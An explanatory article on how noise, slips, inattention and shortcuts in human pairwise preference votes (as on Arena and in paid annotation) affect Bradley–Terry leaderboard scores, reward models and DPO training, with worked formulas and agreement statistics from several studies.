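# Noise and User Error in Human Preference Labels

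## How pairwise votes are collected and turned into scores

A human preference label records which of two AI language model responses a person judged better, or that the person judged them equal. AI companies collect these labels to train models towards responses that people like, and public websites collect them to rank models. The labels contain errors because some people press the wrong button, some choose without reading, and some would choose differently if they saw the same pair again next week. Statisticians call this unwanted variation noise. Each label is treated as a vote, and both training and ranking begin by turning many votes into numerical scores.

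Comparison suits tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a poem, because most people can say which of two poems they prefer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models with human feedback, Lambert adds that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked only which response is better because it is hard to get a large and varied public to apply one grading scale consistently.

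### Paid annotators

A company that wants votes for training usually buys them from a data vendor, which recruits the annotators. The two firms agree on detailed written instructions, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI once published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which include pages of guidance on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, spread over several batches, and says that buyers throw away much of the first batches while they are still working out what they want.

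The annotator sees a prompt, or a whole conversation, with two candidate responses and marks a preference on a scale. Anthropic's scale for early versions of its model Claude had eight points, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. It had no midpoint, so an annotator who thought the responses equal still had to favor one. Other scales have five points, with a tie in the middle. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces each judgement to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response for training, which discards the strength of the preference.

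Companies also collect votes from their own customers, as when ChatGPT shows a user two responses side by side. Very few developers publish human votes along with how they collected them, so most of what outsiders know about voting at scale comes from public platforms.

### Arena

Arena is the best known of these platforms. The research organisation LMSYS ran it from April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It then became a company, LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Visitors use it for free and are not paid.

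A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and the site shows responses from two randomly drawn models side by side, with the models' names hidden. The visitor may keep chatting with both models until one seems better, and then votes for either model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, and visitors may vote as often as they like. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site draws two new models after each vote.

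A redesign in May 2025 let visitors continue the same conversation after voting. Two newly drawn models then both receive the winning response as part of the conversation history. After a vote of "tie" or "both are bad", each model instead receives the response from its own side. A mis-click therefore records the wrong winner and also carries the wrong response into the next comparison. In a release of about 140,000 conversations, LMArena (2025) found that around 70% of votes were the first in their session. One session had at least 118 votes.

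*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses Arena's public log of votes from 2023 and 2024. For each vote, the log records the two models, the button pressed, the time, the language of the prompt, some length counts and a scrambled identifier that LMSYS derived from the voter's network address. The identifier corresponds only roughly to a person, since a household can share an address and one person can use several. About a fifth of all votes in the log are "both are bad" (19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024). The 2025 release adds the full conversations, a session number and the position of each vote within its session. LMArena's list of key fields for the release doesn't include how sure the voter was.

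The platform had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users in January 2024. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users across all its services. On 22 November, its text-only leaderboard ranked 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,527 and 1,520 points, and the next eight models scored between 1,501 and 1,512.

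A company that pays annotators can learn each one's habits, which helps it catch errors, but a public platform with unpaid voters seldom sees enough votes from one person to do so. Chiang and colleagues compare Arena's early data with a training dataset from Anthropic, in which 143 people produced 338,704 conversations, roughly 2,400 each. Arena's 243,329 conversations came from 90,051 users, fewer than three each. Unpaid votes can also end up shaping models because, according to Arena's *How It Works*, the platform shares some of its users' feedback with model developers.

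### From votes to scores

A leaderboard needs one number per model, and votes supply only the results of individual contests. The usual way across is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a score $s$ and sets the chance that A beats B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the score gap, $s_A - s_B$, often written $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$. With a gap of 0, the chance is 50%. With a gap of 0.2, $e^{-0.2}$ is about 0.82, so the chance is 1/1.82, or about 55%. With a gap of 2.2, $e^{-2.2}$ is about 0.11, so the chance is 1/1.11, or about 90%. The curve then flattens, so doubling the gap to 4.4 raises the chance only to about 99%.

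Only the gaps between scores matter, and adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. LMArena fixed an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. The four-digit numbers on the leaderboard are a linear rescaling of the fitted scores.

The standard method for estimating the scores from the votes is maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each recorded vote. The product of these probabilities measures how well the scores account for the votes, and a computer adjusts the scores to make it as large as possible. With only two models, the best-fitting score gap can be calculated by hand. If A wins 55 votes out of 100, the gap is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2, and if A wins 90, it is $\ln(90/10)$, or about 2.2. With hundreds of models, the computer fits all the scores at once. Beating a strong opponent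 then counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models that were never compared directly can still be compared through the opponents they share.

A basic fit in *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind LMArena's leaderboard, uses only three columns of data: the names of the two models and the winner. It uses no information about the voter, although votes may be filtered beforehand. Arena corrects for showing some models more often than others, and its leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it can appear.

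The formula allows two outcomes but Arena has four buttons, so ties need a convention. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Arena uses. A tie counts as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote counts as two matches with the same result, so every vote has the same total weight. If A gets 60 votes, B gets 20, and 20 people call a tie, this convention gives 70 against 30, a gap of 0.85. Leaving the ties out gives 60 against 20, a gap of 1.10. Arena also publishes a ranking without ties, in which the second-placed model loses about a quarter of its votes, keeping 15,792 of 20,779. In *Human level representation?*, ehalit and other Hugging Face users discussed early ranking code that treated "both are bad" as a tie and gave each model half a win, so finding both answers useless had the same effect on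 the scores as finding them equally good.

Each score comes with a confidence interval. In mid-November 2026 Arena put the leading text model at 1,526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes and the runner-up at 1,522 ± 5 on 20,779. The intervals overlap, so the order of the two was unsettled. Arena reports this uncertainty as a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could hold given all the models' intervals, which was 1 to 3 for both. The intervals account for chance in which votes came in, and they narrow as votes accumulate, whether or not the voters read the responses. Chiang and colleagues chose a method that keeps the interval around the best-fitting score valid even when the Bradley–Terry formula is only an approximation, but it does not measure how carefully people voted.

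### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

Training uses the same formula to score single responses instead of whole models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that this leaves much less evidence for each score. In the Arena data they cite, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is over 26,000 per model. In training data, a response typically appears in only one comparison. One vote is not enough to determine a response's score, and the company also needs scores for responses that no one has judged yet.

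It therefore trains a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number $r(x, y)$. For each vote, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This is maximum likelihood again, with the network's outputs as the scores. If the network already scores the chosen response 2.2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.1 and the network changes little. If it scores the rejected response 2.2 higher, the loss is about 2.3 and the correction is large.

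In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its average score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant $\beta$ times a measure of how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model could move toward kinds of text on which the reward model is unreliable. No person judges the new responses during this stage, so training is guided by whatever the reward model has learned from the votes, including mistaken ones.

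Rafailov and colleagues then showed that one can skip the reward model, and they called the resulting method direct preference optimization, or DPO. For any given reward there is exactly one language model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty. To get it, take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is very expensive to compute. But both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so it cancels as soon as Bradley–Terry takes the difference. What is left involves only the language model itself:

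$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the chosen response, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy of the starting model, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all votes. Lowering this loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the model orders differently from the annotator's label, including pairs that the model has right but the annotator labelled backwards.

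### Upsets and mistakes

The leaderboard, the reward model and DPO thus all assume that people sometimes vote for the weaker competitor because the two are close. The weaker side should win 45 votes in 100 at a gap of 0.2, 10 at a gap of 2.2, and fewer than one at a gap of 5. Sun and colleagues make a similar assumption about annotators, whose chance of putting two responses in the right order rises from 50% towards 100% as the difference in quality grows. Upsets of this sort do no harm, because the size of the gap is estimated from how often they occur.

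A vote from someone who has not read the responses goes to the weaker side half the time, whether the gap in scores is 0.2 or 5. The standard Bradley–Terry formula has no term for such votes, although extended versions add one. Without that term, the fit can account for them only by changing the scores, which usually shrinks the gap. If A gets 90 votes out of 100, the fitted gap is 2.2 whether ten people really preferred B or all hundred preferred A and ten of them pressed the wrong button.

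## The kinds of mistaken vote and how they are modelled

A person who would prefer response A after reading carefully can vote for B by mistake. She can slip and press the wrong button, vote without reading, or take a shortcut, such as picking the longer response or the one that came first.

Other surprising votes are not careless. Someone can read both responses closely, find them almost equal, and choose B today and A next week. Someone else may have no preference and vote only because the site asks them to. Other people genuinely disagree and prefer B, and a company that deleted their votes as errors would lose information it paid for.

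People also take shortcuts when they can't judge what matters. An annotator who doesn't know whether a medical claim is true has to go by something else, such as length or a confident tone. Reward models often overrate long answers and answers that agree with the user, and underrate factual correctness. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes this known fault largely to unreliable votes based on such shortcuts.

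Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In a 1964 study by Philip Converse, people who were asked the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers on several issues. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference, which a company can reasonably train on.

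Apparent disagreement can also come from unclear instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each can vote consistently, so asking them the same question again would not reveal the problem.

Votes on a public platform are hard to sort into these groups. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, call votes cast without effort "apathetic" and votes between responses that are hard to rank "arbitrary". They want to keep the arbitrary votes, because if the leading models do equally well on most real prompts, the scores should reflect that. But on an open-ended prompt, apathetic and arbitrary votes often look the same.

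### Variation without error

In 1927, before the Bradley–Terry model, the psychologist Louis Thurstone described in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how even a careful observer judges the same two samples of handwriting differently on different occasions. He supposed that each sample makes an impression whose strength varies around a typical value, following a normal distribution, and that the observer picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. The closer two samples are in quality, the more often the choice changes, so the difference between them can be estimated from how often each wins. In Thurstone's simplest version, a sample that wins 84% of the time is 1.41 standard deviations better. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the very similar logistic one.

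In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone wrote that no outside standard determines which judgement is correct, so his proportions count similar judgements rather than correct ones.

Thurstone's law mainly described one observer who judges each pair many times. He thought it would extend to a group whose members judge each pair once, provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Preference data nearly always come from a group. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes annotators who each have a fixed personal bias about every response and always pick the one that seems better to them. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the group's votes fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A 90% vote for A can therefore mean that every voter prefers A nine times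 in ten, or that nine voters in ten always prefer it.

In 1959 another psychologist, Duncan Luce, derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. It follows that every option has a fixed weight and that people choose in proportion to the weights. With weights $e^{s_A}$ and $e^{s_B}$, the chance of choosing A is $e^{s_A}/(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})$, which is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula. The odds also multiply along a chain, so if A beats B by 9 to 1 and B beats C by 9 to 1, A must beat C by 81 to 1. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) reports widespread dissatisfaction with the axiom and mentions a popular alternative by Amos Tversky, in which people eliminate options one feature at a time.

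### The lapse rate

Thurstone and Luce described people who are paying attention. Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, added a term for lapses, when people blink, lose concentration or hit the wrong key. A typical experiment measures how often an observer detects a pattern as its contrast increases. Lapses usually keep the detection rate slightly below 100%, even at high contrast. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* combines all of these into one lapse rate of 2%, which puts the ceiling at 99% because half the lapses produce the right answer by chance.

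Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, show how ignoring lapses can distort a fitted curve. An observer completes six blocks of trials and gets the first 49 right in the easiest block. On the 50th he blinks and guesses wrong. If the analyst requires the curve to reach 100%, the only way to fit this one miss is to make the whole curve shallower, and its slope falls from 1.045 to 0.560. If the analyst allows a ceiling below 100%, the slope is 1.062 and the estimated lapse rate is 1.4%. The standard Bradley–Terry fit also has a ceiling of 100%, so careless votes distort it in the same way.

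### One formula for slips and inattention

Let $p$ be the chance that a careful vote goes to A, and let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate, the chance that the recorded vote is the opposite of the careful one. A recorded vote for A is either a careful vote for A that came through intact, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p$, or a careful vote for B that flipped, with probability $\varepsilon(1-p)$. Together:

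$$P(\text{recorded vote for A}) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this model for training votes, with $\varepsilon$ below one half.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model inattention instead. With probability $\eta$, the attention rate, the annotator judges with care, and otherwise the vote is a coin flip:

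$$P(\text{recorded vote for A}) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

The two formulas are identical when $\varepsilon = (1-\eta)/2$. A coin flip matches the careful answer half the time, so 20% inattention has the same effect as a flip rate of 10%. Psychophysicists use both conventions. Wichmann and Hill's lapse rate includes only wrong answers, like $\varepsilon$, while *Psychophysical measurements in children* counts every lapse, like $1-\eta$, so its 5% lapse rate lowers the ceiling to 97.5%.

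Collecting more votes doesn't help distinguish slips from inattention if both occur at random, because an inattentive vote has a 50% chance of being flipped, so it looks like a vote with a high slip rate. To tell them apart, an analyst needs other evidence, such as how long each vote took or whether a person's unexpected votes come in runs.

It is also hard to tell which votes are wrong. Suppose 90% of careful votes go to A and the flip rate is 10%. Out of 100 recorded votes, 18 go to B. Nine of these come from people who prefer B and nine from people who prefer A but voted for B by mistake. With the same flip rate, about 94% of the votes for B are flips when A's score is 5 higher, but only about 12% are when it is 0.2 higher. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how accurately anyone can tell from one vote whether it was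 flipped. Even an analyst who knows the true gap and starts from even odds of a flip will be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{\text{gap}})$, which is 45% at a gap of 0.2 and 0.7% at a gap of 5.

Asking the same person twice only partly helps to distinguish inattention from uncertainty. Liu and colleagues model the chance that the two answers match as $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta(1-\delta)$, where $\eta$ is the chance that the annotator reads the pair and $\delta$ is the chance that a careful person is unsure enough to guess on the second occasion. An annotator who ignores 20% of pairs and is otherwise certain ($\eta = 0.8$, $\delta = 0$) matches her earlier answer 90% of the time, as does one who reads every pair but is unsure about 20% of them ($\eta = 1$, $\delta = 0.2$).

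### How uniform error shrinks gaps

If 90% of careful votes go to A, the true gap is 2.20. If 20% of votes are inattentive, the recorded share is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.82$, and the fitted gap falls to $\ln(0.82/0.18)$, or 1.52. The same error rate affects small and large gaps differently:

| True gap | Careful votes for A | Recorded votes for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 0.16 |
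| 2.2 | 90.0% | 82.0% | 1.52 |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 |

At a flip rate of 10%, the recorded share can't exceed 90%, so the fitted gap between two models can't exceed 2.20, however much better one of them is. Flipped votes also distort training. *ROPO* (2024) proves that if DPO fits such votes perfectly, the trained model's preference probability is off by $2\varepsilon\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. At the same 10% flip rate, the error is eight percentage points when $p$ is 0.9, one point when it is 0.55, and zero when it is 0.5.

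Comparisons with a clear favorite can reveal this kind of error. In the chain from A to C, a flip rate of 10% reduces each 9-to-1 advantage to about 4.6 to 1. By Luce's rule, A should then beat C by about 21 to 1, or 95% of the time, but A's recorded share would be 89%. With enough votes, an analyst could estimate the total error rate from this shortfall, much as psychophysicists estimate the lapse rate from the ceiling.

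That works only if people are as careless about easy pairs as about hard ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, offer a second model in which carelessness multiplies every gap by a number between 0 and 1. It suits a hasty reader who still notices a terrible answer. Multiplying by 0.69 also turns 90% into 82%, but at a gap of 5 it leaves A with 97% of the votes. The votes still follow Luce's rule, so they look like those of careful people judging models that are closer together.

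### Order and the number of votes

With unlimited votes, uniform error doesn't reverse the order of two models as long as the error rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The recorded share differs from one half by $(1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac{1}{2})$, which then has the same sign as $p-\tfrac{1}{2}$.

On a leaderboard of many models, the order is also preserved if every pair meets equally often, because the better model still has the higher win rate against each shared opponent. Uneven matchmaking can change the order. Suppose A has a true score of 5 and has faced only C, whose score is 0. B has a score of 4.4 and has faced only D, whose score is 2.2. D has also faced C. If 10% of votes are flipped, the estimated gap between A and C shrinks from 5 to 2.14. The gaps between B and D and between D and C each shrink from 2.2 to 1.52. This puts B 3.04 above C, so B ranks above A no matter how many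 votes are collected. Arena's correction for uneven exposure should limit this problem among models that have all faced one another.

Luo and colleagues give a similar condition for models that score responses by their features. If the features are spread symmetrically, random flips shrink the fitted weights but leave their proportions unchanged.

Close comparisons need many votes, and votes are usually limited. If $p$ is 0.55, the careful share has a lead of five percentage points over half. With $n$ votes, chance moves the share by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes around 384 votes for the lead to be 1.96 times that size, the usual standard for 95% confidence. A flip rate of 10% cuts the lead to four points and raises the requirement to about 600 votes. A flip rate of 20% cuts the lead to three points and raises the requirement to about 1,070.

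The number of votes needed near $p = 0.5$ grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is about 1.6 times as many at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.8 times as many at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ as at $\varepsilon = 0$. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for a corrected form of DPO gives the same growth. It limits the error in the trained model to a multiple of $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $n$ is the number of votes, so $n$ must grow as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ to keep the bound constant.

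If a fraction $\eta$ of votes are attentive and the rest are coin flips, a platform needs $1/\eta^2$ times as many votes. When half of all votes are coin flips, that is four times as many, but it would be only twice as many if the platform could identify the coin flips and delete them. Extra votes restore precision but don't undo the shrinkage, so the estimate converges on a gap that is too small.

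### Errors that depend on the responses

A shortcut does more harm than a coin flip because it favors one side. Let $b$ be the chance that the shortcut favors A. The recorded share for A is $\eta p + (1-\eta)b$, which becomes the attention formula when $b$ is one half. Suppose A is more accurate and gets 55% of careful votes, but B is longer and 20% of voters pick the longer response. A's share is $0.8 \times 0.55$, or 44%, so B wins. At that rate, the shortcut reverses any careful majority for A below 62.5%, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong result look more certain.

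Picking the first response is less harmful if the site randomises the order, because $b$ then averages one half and the shortcut acts like inattention. Randomising doesn't help when voters pick the longer response, because a response's length doesn't depend on its position.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary with the content and with how the two responses compare. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences as weighted sums of features, with flip rates from 10% to 40%, and measured the angle between the fitted weights and the true ones. Standard DPO was off by about 9 degrees with correct labels. The error averaged about 22 degrees when flips were random and about 34 degrees when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

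Error rates can also vary with how close a comparison is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates annotators who judge which of two preferences is stronger and err more often when the strengths are similar. Luo and colleagues show that flips in close comparisons cannot be distinguished from ordinary upsets, so these flips bias the estimated gaps whatever method the analyst uses.

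Incentives also affect lapse rates. In the theoretical model of *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), attention takes effort, and simulated lapse rates fell from 21% to 1% as the rewards for accuracy rose. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* gives another reason to doubt that the lapse rate is fixed, since some apparent lapses are deliberate attempts to try the other option.

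### Choices that go in a circle

Sometimes people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such choices are intransitive, and no set of scores can reproduce them, because A would have to score above itself. Careless voting with a uniform error rate doesn't change which option the majority prefers in each pair, so it can't turn a consistent order into a cycle that persists as more votes are collected.

Careful voters can produce a cycle of preferences when they disagree. Suppose a third of voters rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. A shortcut, such as judging by length, can have a similar effect because it mixes a second ordering with the first.

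Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such mixtures, mostly in the choices of language models, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, such as which joke is funnier or which person a runaway car should hit. In nearly every case, the inconsistencies were too large for a single ordering with random noise to explain. They fitted a mixture of several orderings, each with its own share of coin-flip answers, using the attention formula with $\alpha$ in place of $1-\eta$. The mixture often predicted new choices better than one ordering did. For human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, the fitted weights were spread over the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings.

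A circle in one person's votes (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) is weak evidence of carelessness when the responses are close in quality. Someone who flips a coin for each of the three pairs produces a circle 25% of the time. A careful voter whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula produces one 24% of the time when the score gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.2. With gaps of 2.2, this falls to about 2%, so a circle among clearly different responses is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

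## How often people disagree with each other and with themselves

Researchers count mismatches between two people's answers to the same comparison (inter-annotator agreement) or between one person's answers to it on two occasions (test–retest agreement). Not every mismatch is a mistake, but researchers can't count flipped votes directly because no dataset records what each person would have chosen with more care.

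### Two people, one comparison

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two people give the same answer, but it depends heavily on how researchers treat ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from different AI systems and could call a tie. Two people gave the same answer 44.0% of the time and picked opposite ideas 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one person picked an idea and the other called a tie. If ties had not been allowed and undecided people had guessed, about half of those cases would have become matches, and agreement would have been at most 67%. Counting only opposite picks as disagreement would put agreement at 90% for the same answers.

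Ties had a similar effect in MT-Bench, an early set of test questions for chatbots. *MindTailor* (2026) repeats figures published by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, which show about 63% agreement with ties as a third answer and 81% without them. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared specially trained in-house annotators with an outside group on 209 pairs of responses. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%.

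Two people who flip coins agree half the time, so many researchers correct for luck. The usual correction is Cohen's κ (kappa):

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The score is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Fleiss' κ and Krippendorff's α extend the idea to larger groups. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed 56.0% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the corrected figure is 0.06/0.50, or 0.12, close to the reported α of 0.118. Everyone in that sample had passed two attention checks, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Agreement was higher in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where three people compared each of 400 pairs of replies in conversations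 about dementia care and reached a κ of 0.52.

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets have much higher figures, but they use a more lenient measure, a weighted κ that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. "A slightly better" against "B slightly better" therefore lowers κ only slightly, although the two votes are opposites. *HelpSteer2* (2024) contains ratings of single responses from 0 to 4. Its weighted κ for helpfulness was 0.465 at first and 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each rating. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five votes on each comparison, on a six-point scale with no tie, and reports a weighted κ of 0.890.

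Wang and colleagues calculated that figure after cleaning the data. They kept the three votes on each comparison that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points. This cleaning can create agreement that wasn't in the original votes. If five people flip coins between A and B, at least three of them always match, so keeping the best-matching three would produce perfect agreement from random votes. With six grades instead of two options, the effect is weaker but still raises agreement. Wang and colleagues credit the high figure partly to this step, along with recruiting strictly and removing annotators who performed badly.

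| Source | Task | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 2023 (history), from *MindTailor* | Compare chatbot answers | Human evaluators | 63% with ties, 81% without |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, 2024 (history) | Compare answers on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and tables | Two groups of annotators | 70%; 4.5% opposite |
| *HelpSteer2*, 2024 (history) | Rate helpfulness from 0 to 4 | About 1,000 annotators | Weighted κ 0.465, then 0.706 after review |
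| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Compare answers, including code and 13 languages | More than 6,400 annotators | Weighted κ 0.890 after cleaning |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026 | Pick the more persuasive argument | People who passed attention checks | 56.0%; α 0.118 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 2026 | Compare replies in dementia care | Three people per pair | κ 0.52 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover*, 2026 | Compare research ideas | Human annotators | 44.0%; 10% opposite |

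The rows can't be ranked because their tasks, scales and treatment of ties differ. The oldest rows also cover much weaker models, whose answers may have been easier to tell apart.

### One person, two occasions

Having the same person repeat a comparison rules out differences between people as a cause of disagreement. Few researchers do this, because a repeated comparison costs as much as a new one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people from the recruitment site Prolific, paid $14 an hour, compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT in their own lives. For each question, a model wrote one answer using notes about the person and one without them. The researchers picked pairs in which the notes had made a substantial difference.

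Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called that answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it only "slightly better". The participants were the real audience for the answers, so unfamiliarity with the question can't explain why they changed their preferences.

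To turn such a figure into an error rate, suppose that each person has a fixed preference and that each recorded vote flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$. Two votes then match if neither flips or if both do:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

If $A$ is the agreement rate, the flip rate is $\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}\right)$. For 68% agreement, the square root is 0.6 and $\varepsilon$ is 20%, the same flip rate as if labelers were inattentive and chose at random 40% of the time.

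The same result could arise without any slips, so that 20% is not a measured slip rate. A person who leans towards A strongly enough to choose it 80% of the time would also match herself in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of cases. In a Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1.39 on every pair would produce this result. The lower figure for slight preferences fits this explanation, since a uniform slip rate would affect slight and strong preferences equally. But the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance.

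Ties also push the estimate up. All 75 comparisons had started with a preference, but the scale included "about the same", so moving from "slightly better" to a tie counted as a mismatch even though the participant hadn't reversed her preference. Memory and habit lower the estimate, because someone who remembers her earlier choice will tend to repeat it, and someone who always picks the longer answer will match herself every time, however poor her judgement. The true slip rate could therefore be above or below 20%.

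The figure is imprecise even if its assumptions hold. With 75 comparisons, the usual 95% margin runs from about 57% to 79% agreement, or a flip rate between 12% and 31%. The real margin is wider because only ten people supplied the data. The flip rate also depends on the formula. Liu and colleagues' formula for repeated answers allows one lapse per pair of answers, not two. With no uncertainty, 68% agreement would then mean that annotators paid attention only 36% of the time, a flip rate of 32%. Liu and colleagues expect a fully committed annotator to give the same answer again with few exceptions. If the participants were paying attention, the 12 reversals or retreats among 46 strong preferences count against that expectation.

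Converting agreement between people into a flip rate works no better, because the result includes every honest difference of opinion. The 81% agreement in MT-Bench becomes a flip rate of 11%, and the 56% agreement on persuasive arguments becomes 33%.

A model can predict people's votes more accurately than people repeat their own. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, and describes this as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. But a model could score well above that figure, because a retest compares two noisy votes and a prediction test involves only one. If all the mismatches were slips, 73.9% agreement would mean that about 15% of votes were slips, and a perfect model would match the other 85%. Taking the majority of several people's votes also cancels out some individual noise. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model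 matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, although two people matched each other only 56.0% of the time.

People also vary when the question has little to do with preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a scale from 1 to 5. They later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Depending on the kind of similarity, 16 to 19 of 24 ratings were identical the second time.

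### Shifting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues made the broadest search for people who contradict themselves, using two public datasets. Both contain scores on a scale up to 100, not pairwise votes. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 crowdworkers talked with language models about topics of their choice and scored the responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI would be. A question about the weather marked 0 on the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked 100.

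Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within a person. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (35.7%).

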